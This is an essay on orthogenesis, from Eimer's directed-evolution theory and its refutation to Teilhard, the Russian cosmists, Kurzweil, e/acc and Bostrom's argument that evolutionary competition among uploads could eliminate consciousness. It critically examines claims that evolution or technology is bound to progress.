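# Orthogenesis and the assumption of progress in posthuman and AI futures

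## What orthogenesis claimed and why biologists abandoned it

Orthogenesis is the theory that evolution follows fixed lines because causes inside organisms direct variation, leaving natural selection little or no role. The name joins the Greek words for "straight" and "origin". The theory had a strong following from the late nineteenth century until the 1930s, especially among palaeontologists, but hardly any biologist defends it today. The idea that evolution is progress has lasted much better. Some writers, including the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the Russian cosmists, have expected that progress to continue beyond humanity, while others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have warned that evolution may lead to outcomes nobody would want. Knowing what the biologists of the 1890s got wrong helps in judging such forecasts, and their mistakes were not quite the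 ones their critics later described.

Natural selection is the spread of heritable traits whose bearers leave more descendants. Suppose that a tenth of the beetles in a wood have thick shells and that birds eat fewer of them, so that each leaves, on average, 1.1 surviving offspring for every one left by a thin-shelled beetle. If offspring inherit their parents' shell type, thick-shelled beetles make up about 11 per cent of the population after one generation and about 93 per cent after fifty. Their higher fitness means only that they reproduce more successfully in that wood. Without the birds, they may have lower fitness than thin-shelled beetles because growing a thick shell uses resources. Fitness does not measure moral worth, and the process does not aim at thick shells. Explaining the shells by a goal towards which the beetles were heading would be teleology.

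Selection needs a varied supply of small heritable differences to work on. The most famous advocate of orthogenesis attacked the theory of natural selection on this point.

### Eimer's butterflies

The zoologist Wilhelm Haacke coined the word "orthogenesis" in 1893, and Theodor Eimer, professor of zoology at Tübingen, made it famous. Eimer had argued for "definitely directed evolution" since his 1874 study of the wall lizards of Capri. He presented his case to a congress of zoologists in Leiden on 19 September 1895, and the address appeared in English in 1898 as *On Orthogenesis and the Impotence of Natural Selection in Species-Formation*. He was arguing against August Weismann, his former teacher, who held, as Darwin never had, that selection accounts for every trait an organism has.

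The fullest evidence concerns swallowtail butterflies and their relatives. In *Orthogenesis der Schmetterlinge* (1897), Eimer started from species whose wings carry eleven dark stripes, running lengthwise to the body when the wings are spread, which he took to be the original pattern. Other species have only seven stripes. In the common European swallowtail, the stripes have shortened and merged into spots; in an East Asian relative, black cross-bars have appeared; and in a North American group, black spreads outward from the base of the wings until little remains except rows of pale spots. Eimer believed he saw the same sequence (stripes, spots, cross-bars, a single colour) in lizards, birds, mammals, beetles and snails, and he called it a general law. However, the butterflies were all living species, so he had to infer which patterns came first. He supported this inference with the order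 in which markings change as young animals grow up.

Eimer next argued that the markings were useless to the animals that had them. A new mark typically starts as a barely visible dot on a few individuals of one species and is a fixed feature of another. A dot that small could hardly save a butterfly's life. The same stages recur in separate lines of descent, and sometimes one sex has reached a stage that the other has not. Some marks fade again or disappear as the black spreads. Eimer also gathered a few hundred snails of one species within a few steps on a roadside at Bordighera, and his student Maria von Linden sorted them into 53 connected patterns. He asked what survival value all 53 could have.

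From this Eimer concluded that selection could weed out harmful traits and strengthen those that were already useful, but could not create new ones. Darwin had compared selection to an architect who builds with stones fallen from a cliff. Physical laws fix the shape of each stone, he argued, but the building owes far more to the architect's skill. Eimer used the same comparison to argue that if the stones come in only a few shapes, and always in the same order, the architect has very little left to decide.

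Eimer attributed orthogenesis to climate and food. He thought they acted on the body's physical and chemical make-up, which could respond in only a few ways, much as a solution can form only certain crystals. His best evidence came from the entomologist Max Standfuss, who warmed swallowtail pupae from Zurich and obtained adults like those that fly in Syria in August. Eimer inferred that heat had also produced the southern forms in nature, and that their descendants had inherited the change.

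Directed evolution, in its scientific versions, involved no striving and did not have to mean improvement. Eimer was a materialist, and by "inner causes" he meant physiology. He rejected the botanist Carl Nägeli's idea of an inner principle of perfection, which he thought amounted to a life force, and remarked that a zoologist, who meets so many degenerate organs, would hardly have come up with it. The trends he described in butterflies ended in simplicity and drab colour. Others described trends that ended in extinction. Their main example was the Irish elk, an extinct giant deer with antlers up to three and a half metres across and 40 kilograms in weight. According to UCLouvain's *Orthogenesis and "Runaway Evolution"*, a university lesson, the theory held that only variation towards larger antlers was available, so the antlers grew until they killed off the species.

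### How the case fell apart

Eimer's mechanism depended on the inheritance of acquired characters. A pattern that warmth had produced in the parents had to reappear, at least in part, in offspring raised without that warmth. Later geneticists found no general process of this kind. A pupa that develops differently in the warm shows that one set of genes can produce more than one pattern, not that offspring inherit the change. Breeding experiments also failed to show that variation was limited to a few fixed directions, as his theory required. Mutations arose in many directions, regardless of the organism's needs or the course its ancestors had taken. For a trend to sustain itself, heredity would have needed some way to preserve the trend's past direction or steer it towards an end, and nobody could find either. Palaeontologists held on to orthogenesis longest, as UCLouvain notes, since they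 could not study the mechanisms of variation directly.

But later fossil finds also counted against the theory. Eimer had used the horse as an example of regular change in one direction, and museums long displayed horse fossils in a row, from a dog-sized animal with four toes on its front feet to the large, one-toed *Equus*. Further collecting showed that the family tree had many branches. Browsing and grazing horses lived side by side in North America for millions of years, several lineages became smaller, and every genus except *Equus* died out. Tracing the ancestry of a single survivor produces a line, whatever the shape of the tree. Eimer accepted branching and even counted it as evidence for his view, but branches that evolved in opposite directions were evidence against it, because a shared inner law should have carried them the same way.

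Where a trend really was straight, biologists could explain it by steady natural selection, without an inner drive. The zoologist Ludwig Plate named this orthoselection. As grassland spread and gritty food wore down teeth, for example, horses with taller teeth left more foals for as long as those conditions lasted. If selection causes a trend, the trend should stop or change direction when the environment changes, whereas an inner drive should continue it regardless, even if it becomes harmful.

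Supporters of orthogenesis believed that the Irish elk died out because its antlers kept growing after they had become harmful. In 1974 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould published measurements of 79 skulls and sets of antlers, the first real data in a very old dispute. Larger deer did have disproportionately large antlers, so selection for body size alone could have enlarged them. Gould concluded instead that the antlers were useful in themselves. Biologists had assumed that antlers were weapons, and these were poor ones, but deer also use antlers to impress rivals and mates, and the Irish elk showed the full width of its antlers simply by looking straight ahead. Gould attributed the extinction to a change of climate.

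Eimer scoffed that an enthusiast could take the dark American swallowtails for mimics of another species, if only he could find the biological connection. In 1958 the biologist Jane Van Zandt Brower found that connection. Jays that had learned to avoid the foul-tasting pipevine swallowtail also refused the dark species that resemble it, including the dark female of the tiger swallowtail, one of the forms Eimer had named. He had treated his own failure to see a use as evidence that there was none. Weismann's opposite habit of presuming a use for everything was no better founded. Natural selection doesn't require every marking to be useful, and plenty of small ones may do nothing for their bearers.

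By the middle of the century, the dispute was also about respectability. George Gaylord Simpson, the leading American palaeontologist of the day, wrote in 1953 of "the mysterious inner force", and in 1964 he argued that theories such as those of Pierre Lecomte du Noüy and Edmund Sinnott were theology rather than biology. Ernst Mayr, then editor of the journal *Evolution*, advised a contributor in a letter of January 1948 to avoid the word "orthogenesis" because so many geneticists thought that it "implies some supernatural force". Simpson's charge is fair to du Noüy, who gave evolution a religious goal, but not to Eimer, who proposed a physical mechanism that turned out not to exist. Later theories of ascent can likewise avoid mysticism and still be wrong about the mechanism.

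### Trend, inevitability, improvement, welcome

Talk of evolutionary progress usually conflates several claims, two of which the biologist Francisco Ayala distinguished in 1988. He defined progress as systematic change in a feature along a sequence, with later members showing improvement in that feature. This definition combines a directional change, which anyone can measure, with a judgement of better or worse, which requires a standard. Ayala held that science can settle only whether a change is directional, and he advised biologists to study direction and leave improvement aside.

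Orthogenesis raises four separate claims: that a trend exists, that it is inevitable, that it is an improvement, and that people ought to welcome it. None of the last three follows from the one before it. Brain size increased in the human lineage, but that does not show that it had to. Believers in orthogenesis held that the antlers of the giant deer followed a trend that was both inevitable and ruinous. Bacteria in hospitals predictably grow more resistant to antibiotics where doctors use the drugs heavily, which is an improvement by the standard of bacterial survival, but patients have no reason to be glad of it. Eimer asserted a trend and something close to inevitability, and Nägeli and Haacke added a tendency towards perfection. Concluding that people ought to welcome such a trend requires a moral premise, which biology does not supply.

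### A trend that nothing drives

Even the first claim is uncertain, because a trend can appear without anything driving it. Life seems to have grown more complex if one compares a mammal with a bacterium. Gould argued in *Full House* that this may be a statistical effect, because life began near the lowest complexity at which an organism can function and from there could only become more complex.

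A lineage's complexity can be modelled as a random walk that starts beside a wall representing minimum complexity. At each step the lineage moves one pace away from the wall or one pace back, with equal chance, except at the wall, where it can only move away. After *n* steps its average distance from the wall is close to √(2*n*/π), which is about 8 paces after 100 steps. Out of a thousand such lineages, about 80 would be back at the wall after 100 steps, and about 90 would be eighteen or more paces away. An observer who looked only at the average or at the most complex lineage would see a steady climb, even though any lineage away from the wall is as likely to lose complexity at the next step as to gain it.

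The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea calls a trend of this kind passive. In a driven trend, upward steps outnumber downward ones throughout the range. If the chance of an upward step in the example is 60 per cent, the average after 100 steps is a little over 20, and fewer than one lineage in a hundred is still at the wall. The bottom of the range can therefore help distinguish the two kinds of trend, because in a strongly driven system the simplest forms should disappear as their descendants move up. Bacteria still flourish in enormous numbers, which fits Gould's account but does not prove it, since some branches could be driven while others are not. When McShea reviewed the fossil record of animals in 1996, he found the evidence for a trend in complexity indecisive.

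A passive trend also complicates the idea of inevitability. Given enough lineages and enough time, some lineage will very likely reach great complexity, but no particular lineage is bound to do so.

### What survives

Part of Eimer's complaint was sound, because variation is not equally available in every direction. The biologists Kutschera and Niklas state in a review that no population can ever generate all theoretically possible variants, and that these limits shape the history of life. Some of the limits come from how bodies develop. For example, nearly all mammals, including giraffes, have seven neck vertebrae. The online textbook *Frozen Evolution* treats such constraints as one possible source of trends, and reserves the word orthogenesis for a lineage's tendency to change in a certain way regardless of external selection pressures.

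Mutation is also biased. Suppose two mutations are equally useful and both rare, but one arises five times as often. The population will usually adopt whichever arises first, and about five times out of six that will be the more frequent one. A bias in variation can therefore influence the direction of adaptation, though over short distances and with selection still acting. Livnat (2016) goes much further, proposing that evolved mechanisms in the germ cells make mutation non-accidental and absorb information from selection about how well organisms fit their surroundings. Even so, in his account mutation has no foresight and natural selection still operates.

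The strongest modern case for something like a built-in direction rests on convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar forms. Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist, points to the camera-like eye, which vertebrates and the ancestors of squid and octopus evolved independently. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he argued that few designs work, that lineages evolve them repeatedly, and that something like human intelligence was therefore nearly inevitable once complex life existed. Stephen Jay Gould had argued the opposite in *Wonderful Life* (1989). Looking at the strange animals of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about half a billion years old, he saw no way to predict which of them would leave descendants. He wrote that if the tape of life were rewound and played again, humans would almost certainly not appear.

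Examples alone cannot decide between them. A list of convergences shows that some things evolve repeatedly, but it leaves out those that evolved only once, such as the elephant's trunk or human language. Related species may also converge because they have so much in common to begin with. On the large islands of the Caribbean, *Anolis* lizards have repeatedly evolved the same few body types, but they all descend from earlier *Anolis* lizards. Different species of *Heliconius* butterflies have independently evolved matching wing patterns through the same genes. Selection drives the match because the species are distasteful and gain by sharing a warning signal. Their shared genes also make the match easy to evolve, an explanation Eimer would have recognised.

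Experiments provide better evidence because a laboratory can rerun evolution. In 1988 Richard Lenski set up twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor. They changed in many of the same ways, and all twelve came to grow faster than the ancestor. But after some 31,000 generations, only one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported in 2008 that they had revived frozen ancestors of that population and rerun its evolution. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier and apparently unrelated change had made it possible. This seemed to support Gould. But in 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues selected directly for citrate use and obtained it many times, often within a hundred generations. An ability that evolved rarely under one selection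 regime was therefore almost routine under another. Intelligence that builds machines is known to have evolved only once, and no one has been able to rerun its evolution.

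## Cosmic ascent from Teilhard and the Russian cosmists to the singularity

In *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), Pierre Teilhard de Chardin took human intelligence as a sign of where evolution had been heading all along, and he defended the word "orthogenesis" against biologists who wanted to drop it. Teilhard (1881–1955) worked on the Peking Man fossils in China. His Jesuit superiors forbade him to publish his speculative writings, so the book came out in France only after his death and became a bestseller.

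### Teilhard's argument

Teilhard starts from the idea that all matter has an outside, which science measures, and an inside, which he called the "within". The within is consciousness, and in his view even molecules have an extremely faint form of it. He divided energy in a similar way. Tangential energy, roughly the energy physicists study, links a thing to others as complex as itself, while radial energy draws it towards greater complexity. Under this pull, countless simple particles form a smaller number of complex structures, as atoms form molecules, molecules form cells, and cells form animals.

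According to Teilhard's "law of complexity and consciousness", better organised matter always has a more developed consciousness. Nobody can observe an animal's consciousness directly, so he judged it by the nervous system. Mammals have larger and more folded brains than reptiles, and the meat-eating mammals of the Eocene, some 50 million years ago, had smoother brains than later ones. In insects, too, the nerve centres become concentrated in the head. He concluded that evolution has a direction, towards more brain and therefore more consciousness.

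Teilhard saw human culture as a continuation of evolution. In other animals, diverging branches become separate species, but human populations kept interbreeding and exchanging ideas as they spread. Teilhard called the resulting layer of thought around the planet the noosphere, from the Greek word for mind. He argued that people could have drifted apart for ever on an endless plain, but because the Earth is round, they fill the available space and press against one another. Railways, aircraft and radio add to the pressure by extending each person's reach. Because minds stimulate one another at close quarters, he expected humanity to fuse into a single collective mind.

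Teilhard argued that if evolution is an ascent towards consciousness, it must culminate in a supreme consciousness, the Omega Point. He thought that love joins minds there while each person remains an individual, and that Omega already exists and draws the world towards itself. He admitted that war or disease could in theory end this ascent early, but wrote that "we have higher reasons for being sure that they will not happen".

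Teilhard thought orthogenesis made life's ascent inevitable. Without it, life would only have spread, but with it "there is an ascent of life that is invincible". In a note to his essay *The Formation of the Noosphere* (on the Religion Online site), he defined orthogenesis as a prescribed orientation that offsets chance in heredity. This definition is much closer to the principle of perfection that Eimer rejected than to Eimer's own theory. Teilhard gave natural selection a real role, but thought that living things recognise lucky variations and seize on them from within. On this view, a tiger has long fangs because its ancestors developed and handed on the "soul of a carnivore".

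Many of Teilhard's admirers have tried to keep his vision and drop his biology. In *The Theory of Orthogenesis in the Synthesis of Teilhard de Chardin* (1966), a doctoral thesis defending Teilhard, O'Manique replied that they cannot, because the parts of Teilhard's thought are connected and orthogenesis is essential to the whole.

### How the premises hold up

Complex things did appear later than simple ones, but a random walk that starts at minimum complexity would give the same result without any pull toward it. In a scathing 1961 review of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*, the biologist Peter Medawar found no scientific evidence that evolution has a main track. He remarked that Teilhard had found brain growth in every line of descent "except only in those in which it does not occur". Teilhard's account leaves out plants because they have no nervous system to measure. Humans rank highest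 largely because the measure is brains, and a ranking by photosynthesis would put something else at the top.

Brains have grown in many groups of mammals, though unevenly. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues reported in 2022 that mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains in the first ten million years after the dinosaurs died out, so relative brain size fell before it rose. *Myotragus*, a small goat-like animal that lived on Majorca without predators, evolved a much smaller brain than its mainland relatives. Natural selection can explain both changes, because brains use a lot of energy and a larger one is an advantage only where its benefits outweigh the extra energy it needs.

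Radial energy is harder to defend. Teilhard admitted that his scheme makes the total energy of the universe increase, contrary to the law of conservation. He answered that the increase becomes appreciable only in beings as advanced as humans, but nobody has detected it in humans. Medawar suggested that Teilhard was really describing information, in the engineer's sense. A fertilised human egg contains richer genetic instructions than a bacterium does. Living things can accumulate such instructions without breaking any law of thermodynamics, because they take in energy from outside and give off heat. But information does not pull matter towards greater complexity, as radial energy was supposed to do.

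The link between complexity and consciousness is also looser than Teilhard supposed. About four-fifths of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, yet people born without a cerebellum are conscious. How the parts work together seems to matter more than how much organised tissue there is. Teilhard attributed a trace of consciousness to molecules because he thought nothing wholly new could appear in evolution. But a whole can have a property that its parts lack, as water is wet although individual hydrogen and oxygen atoms are not.

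Medawar also rejected the belief, which Teilhard shared with the biologist Julian Huxley, that cultural and genetic evolution are parts of a single process. Children inherit genes from two parents, but people can learn an idea from anyone and later give it up, so a trend in one process is poor evidence about the other. Teilhard's argument from the round Earth is based on a real cause, since crowding and communication bring people into contact. But contact can lead to war as easily as to union, and Teilhard completed his manuscript around the start of the Second World War.

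The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson knew Teilhard and respected his work on fossils. In *This View of Life* (1964) he objected that Teilhard's conclusions came from Christian mysticism rather than the fossils, and that his claims about evolution failed wherever anyone could test them. The inference to Omega supports his objection, because even a perfectly steady rise in consciousness would not imply a summit, just as counting upwards does not imply a largest number. Teilhard also did not really argue that greater complexity is better. He equated complexity with consciousness, and the growth of consciousness with an approach to God, so a reader who does not share his theology needs some other standard. The philosopher Michael Polanyi complained, in a review reposted as Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), that Teilhard's book was so ambiguous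 that people with opposite views could read it with equal enthusiasm.

The philosopher Eric Steinhart, in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* (2008), thinks Teilhard deserves serious study. Teilhard wrote early and hopefully about computers, genetic engineering and a worldwide communications network. Writers on the far future took up his Omega Point, often without knowing where it came from. Steinhart also hopes that transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, can find allies among liberal Christians. To repair Teilhard's theory, he replaces consciousness with computation. He measures an object's complexity by its "logical depth", roughly the time a computer would need to generate it from a program close to the shortest possible. He counts one computer as more powerful than another if it can simulate the other but the other cannot simulate it.

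Under these definitions, the ascent no longer requires molecules to have feelings. But any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so computing power is largely a measure of memory. The definitions also remove whatever made the ascent attractive. Conscious life may be good in itself, but a planet covered in processors could compute a great deal without supporting any conscious life. Steinhart concedes that nobody can infer with certainty that humanity will reach the later stages. He also notes that the physicist Frank Tipler's version of the Omega Point, a computer of unlimited power at the end of time, requires the universe to collapse, whereas astronomers have found that its expansion is accelerating.

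### The Russian cosmists

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian, expected no ascent unless people worked for it. In *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, which his followers published after his death, he described nature as a blind force that kills. He argued that humanity had a duty to unite, bring nature under control and use science to resurrect everyone who had ever died. People would have to settle other worlds to make room for the resurrected. Fedorov disliked the ordinary idea of progress because it lets each generation feel superior to the parents it replaces. He read the biblical prophecies of doom as conditional warnings, which would come true only if humanity neglected its task. He needed no evidence of a trend, because he was making a moral demand. He measured improvement by the return of the dead rather than by complexity. His plan faces a practical difficulty, since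 most of the dead have left no record from which anyone could reconstruct them.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a schoolteacher and pioneer of rocket theory, was more confident and more ruthless. In *The Monism of the Universe* (1925) and other essays, he held that atoms can feel and that they pass endlessly from one body to another. He reasoned that perfected beings must already inhabit most of the universe because it is so large and old. He wrote that these beings painlessly extinguish primitive, suffering life on other planets and replace it with their own kind, but spare a few planets, including Earth, because evolution there may produce something new. He thought humans should follow their example, chiefly by preventing animals and people he considered defective from reproducing.

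On Tsiolkovsky's premises, getting rid of imperfect creatures is kind, because the atoms of a suffering animal will be happier in a perfect being. If atoms feel nothing, the plan only eliminates creatures that fall short of somebody's standard. Teilhard also called for a "nobly human form of eugenics", though he condemned the idea of one race rising over the death of the others.

Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945), a geochemist, kept closer to things he could measure. He studied how living matter moves chemical elements around the planet, and argued that human thought and labour had become a geological force. People were producing metallic aluminium in bulk, for example, which hardly exists in nature. He adopted the word "noosphere" from Teilhard's friend Édouard Le Roy, and used it to mean a biosphere reshaped by human reason, without an Omega Point. He still held that nervous systems had advanced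 over geological time, with pauses but without retreat. He admitted, however, that he could not explain how thought, which is not a form of energy, changes material processes. In a wartime essay he added that democratic ideals were in tune with the geological process. His chemistry did not support that claim, because human industry changes the planet whether its purpose is harmful or humane.

The term "orthogenesis" properly fits only Teilhard. Vernadsky described a similar one-way growth of brains but proposed no inner cause for it. In Tsiolkovsky's account, advanced beings bring about perfection by deliberate selection, and Fedorov thought that nature left to itself leads only to death.

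### Technology as the driver

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil divided cosmic history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of human intelligence with technology, and the spread of intelligence through the universe, which then "wakes up". Under his law of accelerating returns, each stage creates tools for building the next, so the stages get shorter. He expects the singularity around 2045, with machines improving themselves so fast that they far surpass humans.

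Unlike radial energy, this feedback certainly exists, because engineers use computers to design better computers. Kurzweil's strongest evidence is the cost of computation, which fell roughly exponentially through five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. His evidence for the earlier epochs is weaker. He plots milestones such as the origin of life and the invention of printing, and finds that the gaps between them shrink towards the present. But people know recent history in more detail, so almost any list of milestones will cluster near its author's time.

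In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess follows Kurzweil's account of accelerating technical change to its conclusion. Kurzweil held that, at the pace of the year 2000, all the technical change of the twentieth century would have taken only twenty years. The next such leap would take fourteen years, and the one after that seven. If the intervals keep halving, the fifteenth leap takes about eight hours. The sum 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … never exceeds 28, so an unlimited number of leaps would have to fit into 28 years. Exponential growth with a fixed doubling time never becomes infinite, but Bess points out that it also has to stop. A nuclear chain reaction doubles until it uses up its fuel or blows the fuel apart. The comparison does not show where technological growth will stop, and machines could far surpass people before then.

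Bess also objects that Kurzweil, like Hegel and Teilhard, treats the cosmos as an acorn growing into an oak. Only someone standing outside history could see whether the cosmos is developing this way, so no observation can confirm or refute the claim. This objection counts heavily against the sixth epoch and much less against Kurzweil's dated forecasts, such as human-level machine intelligence by 2029. But even if all those forecasts came true, that would not show that the universe was destined to wake up. Bess thinks humanity has no fixed destiny, and recalls how close it came to nuclear war in October 1962.

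Kurzweil's description of the trend turns it into an improvement. He wrote that evolution brings more complexity, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love, and so "moves inexorably toward our conception of God". His charts track quantities such as the cost of computing, but they do not measure love.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022, appeals to thermodynamics instead. Its founders, who include the physicist Guillaume Verdon, want to speed up AI and economic growth to follow the "will of the universe", a phrase Tsiolkovsky had used as the title of a 1928 essay. They argue that physics favours larger and cleverer civilisations because these capture and use more energy. They draw on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, who studies how an outside supply of energy can drive matter into organised forms.

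England's best-known result, from 2013, is narrower. He derived a minimum for the entropy that a self-copying system must produce. In natural units it is ln(*g*/*δ*) per copy, where *g* is the rate at which the system copies itself and *δ* is the rate at which copies fall apart. If copying is a thousand times faster than decay, the minimum is ln 1000, or about 6.9. This minimum applies to bacteria as well as civilisations, and the formula does not imply that matter tends to exceed it. Hurricanes dissipate enormous amounts of energy without any intelligence. Even if physics did favour intelligent civilisations, showing that anyone ought to help would require a moral premise.

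The futurist John Smart defends the idea that the universe tends towards good. In a 2021 essay he compares the universe to an organism, which evolves unpredictably but also develops through predictable stages. He thinks that intelligent life everywhere will become postbiological, and that networks grow more ethical and empathic as they grow more complex. His main evidence is the work of writers such as Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined over human history. Smart attributes this decline to a growing but largely hidden network of ethics and empathy that holds civilisations together.

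The comparison with an organism is shaky. Embryos develop predictably because natural selection has shaped their development, so Smart has to suppose that universes reproduce too, and nobody has evidence that they do. Even if they did, selection would favour universes that leave many descendants, whether or not life in them is good. His list of developmental stages also ends in senescence and death. When a reader brought up the fall of Rome, from which western Europe took more than a thousand years to recover, Smart answered that it was not much of a fall for the network. History can't count against the theory if every collapse can be treated as a local setback. Smart admits there is little science to prove or disprove his beliefs, but he thinks they are worth arguing.

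### Enhancement without progress

One can favour enhancing human beings without believing any of these stories. Philippe Verdoux, in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (2009), denies that history is a record of improvement but still supports enhancement. He begins with Nick Bostrom's list of 23 categories of existential risk, meaning events that would wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently cripple its prospects. Only one or two of these risks existed before 1945, chiefly the impact of an asteroid or comet, and Verdoux infers that the danger has grown enormously. The count is a crude measure, since some categories are far more likely than others and four of the 23 are labelled only as something unforeseen.

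Verdoux's criticism of how Kurzweil tells history is stronger. Technology solves many problems that technology created. If engineers build microscopic robots to stop other microscopic robots from devouring the planet, people will call it an advance, though they will be about as safe as they were before either kind existed. Kurzweil also compares the present with the short, disease-ridden lives of a few centuries ago. Verdoux cites the anthropologist Mark Cohen, who argued that health declined after people took up farming, and that Europe's city-dwellers between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst-fed and shortest-lived people in history. A graph that starts with them exaggerates the long-run gain. The recent gain is still real. Hunter-gatherers typically lost close to half their children before adulthood, while today about one child in 25 dies before the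 age of five.

Verdoux calls his position "rational capitulationism". He accepts that enhancement technologies will make humanity more likely to destroy itself, but argues that the alternatives are worse. Bans would drive research underground, much as Prohibition failed to stop brewing, and a return to hunting and gathering would starve most of the world's population. People with enhanced minds might also handle dangerous technologies better, but they might equally well build worse weapons, and Verdoux gives no figures to compare the two. His position is still consistent, because he recommends enhancement only as the least dangerous option.

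## Bostrom's argument that evolution may eliminate what we value

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) accepts much of the optimists' account of the past and is willing to call it progress. Life began without minds and later produced creatures that think and feel, and over the last few centuries people have come to live longer, know more and produce more. But he rejects what he calls the "Panglossian view" (after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*), the belief that this record gives good grounds to expect biological, cultural or technological evolution to keep leading in desirable directions. He objects that past success may have been luck, and that even a reliable trend can turn bad. His paper does not mention orthogenesis, and a Panglossian need not believe in it, because one can extrapolate from the past without assuming that an inner drive directs evolution.

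### What survivors can learn from their past

The argument about luck relies on an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because nobody can gather evidence in a place without observers. Suppose life appears on a million planets and dies out on 99.9 per cent of them before observers evolve. Observers then exist on a thousand planets, and all of them look back on a past in which life survived. If life instead dies out on only 1 per cent of the planets, observers exist on 990,000 and look back on the same kind of past. Observers are certain to find such a past in either case, so finding one does not help them tell which case is true.

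This result depends on treating each observer as a random draw from the observers who actually exist. Some philosophers prefer the self-indication assumption, under which people should favour hypotheses that imply more observers, since more observers mean more chances to be one. This multiplies the odds of the case with 990,000 inhabited planets over the case with a thousand by 990, and makes human existence strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Bostrom had rejected that rule in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), partly because it would let a philosopher who had done no experiments be almost certain of whichever cosmological theory predicted the most observers, but the dispute remains open.

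Evidence about timing might avoid the problem. Humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence typically evolved much faster than stars burn out, humans should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it typically took about as long, that would be an odd coincidence, since he thought the two processes were unrelated. He concluded that intelligence typically needs far longer than a star lasts, so it arises only on a few lucky planets, and usually late.

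Carter attributed the delay to "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available. With *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. On the rare planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, the last step comes on average at *nT*/(*n* + 1), halfway through the period for one step and four-fifths of the way through for four. Later models suggest that Earth will become uninhabitable in one to two billion years. That would put humans 70 to 80 per cent of the way through its habitable period, which would fit about three steps. Popular candidates include the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, animals and *Homo sapiens*.

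Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. On their account, Earth's surface was at first unfit for complex cells, animals and humans, and each evolved once life and geology had changed the environment enough. An innovation that seems to have evolved only once may not have been improbable, since other lineages may have achieved it and then died out. Mills and colleagues do not claim that they have refuted Carter or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends Carter's model, partly because it gives the simplest explanation of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. This support is weak so far, because astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the galaxy. If Mills and colleagues are right, the rise of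 intelligence owed less to luck than Carter thought, but its outcome could still be bad.

### Intelligence without anyone to benefit

Most of Bostrom's paper concerns futures in which evolution continues to produce complexity and intelligence while everything people value disappears. In one of them, scientists learn to scan a brain and run its mind on a computer as an upload. Uploads copy themselves, and engineers learn to separate minds into modules and connect modules from different people. An upload that rents arithmetic from a specialist firm works more efficiently than one that does its own sums. It then rents language too, and finally hires an executive module to run its life. More efficient competitors gradually displace the uploads that keep all their own abilities.

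The result could be a rich and inventive economy with no conscious beings in it. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious mind matters equally whether it runs on neurons or silicon. He compares the surviving complexes of modules to companies and states, which are highly organised but which most people value only for what they do for conscious individuals. He concedes that abilities may work best in roughly human-sized bundles, for instance if a language module has to fit the particular mathematics module it works with. He does not show that traded modules would lack consciousness, but he argues that competition would not protect consciousness if it stopped being useful.

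In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have nothing to enjoy. Humans love music, jokes, sport and friendship because the underlying dispositions helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, the fittest worker might do dull, repetitive work without a break to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

### Why modern comfort is weak evidence

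Bostrom argues that modern life, in which people have grown richer under competition, seems remote from these futures because humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium. Their desires evolved under other conditions and no longer maximise reproduction. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. Average income has risen because economies have grown faster than populations. Populations have grown slowly because many people want few children and children take years to mature. Selection could erode this preference for few children. The Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, averaged about nine children per woman in the study he cites.

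Uploads would not have to wait for children to grow up, since a copy of an adult mind is already an adult. If the number of uploads doubled every month while the economy doubled every year, average income would fall to about 1/2,000 of its starting level within a year. In practice, poverty would stop the copying before then, with most uploads living close to subsistence.

Evolution might preserve some of what we value, because it has often favoured extravagant displays. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow it, and human humour or music may show a quick mind. Bostrom doubts that this would save play or consciousness. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, whereas uploads can reproduce by copying. Advanced minds could also prove their qualities more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect them, just as lenders today trust bank statements more than a Rolex.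 And some displays have little value in themselves, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs of the American Northwest publicly destroyed their own wealth.

### Two ways to be outcompeted

Bostrom's term "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing, refers to agents that keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. Rivals might drive them to extinction, or they might survive and even multiply while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero.

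Suppose eudaemonic agents begin as 99 per cent of a population and grow by 2 per cent a year, while their rivals grow by 3 per cent. The two groups are equal in number when (1.03/1.02)*ᵗ* = 99, which takes about 471 years. By then there are about 11,000 times as many eudaemonic agents as at the start, so their decline to half the population need not have harmed any of them. After a thousand years they make up about 0.6 per cent of the population.

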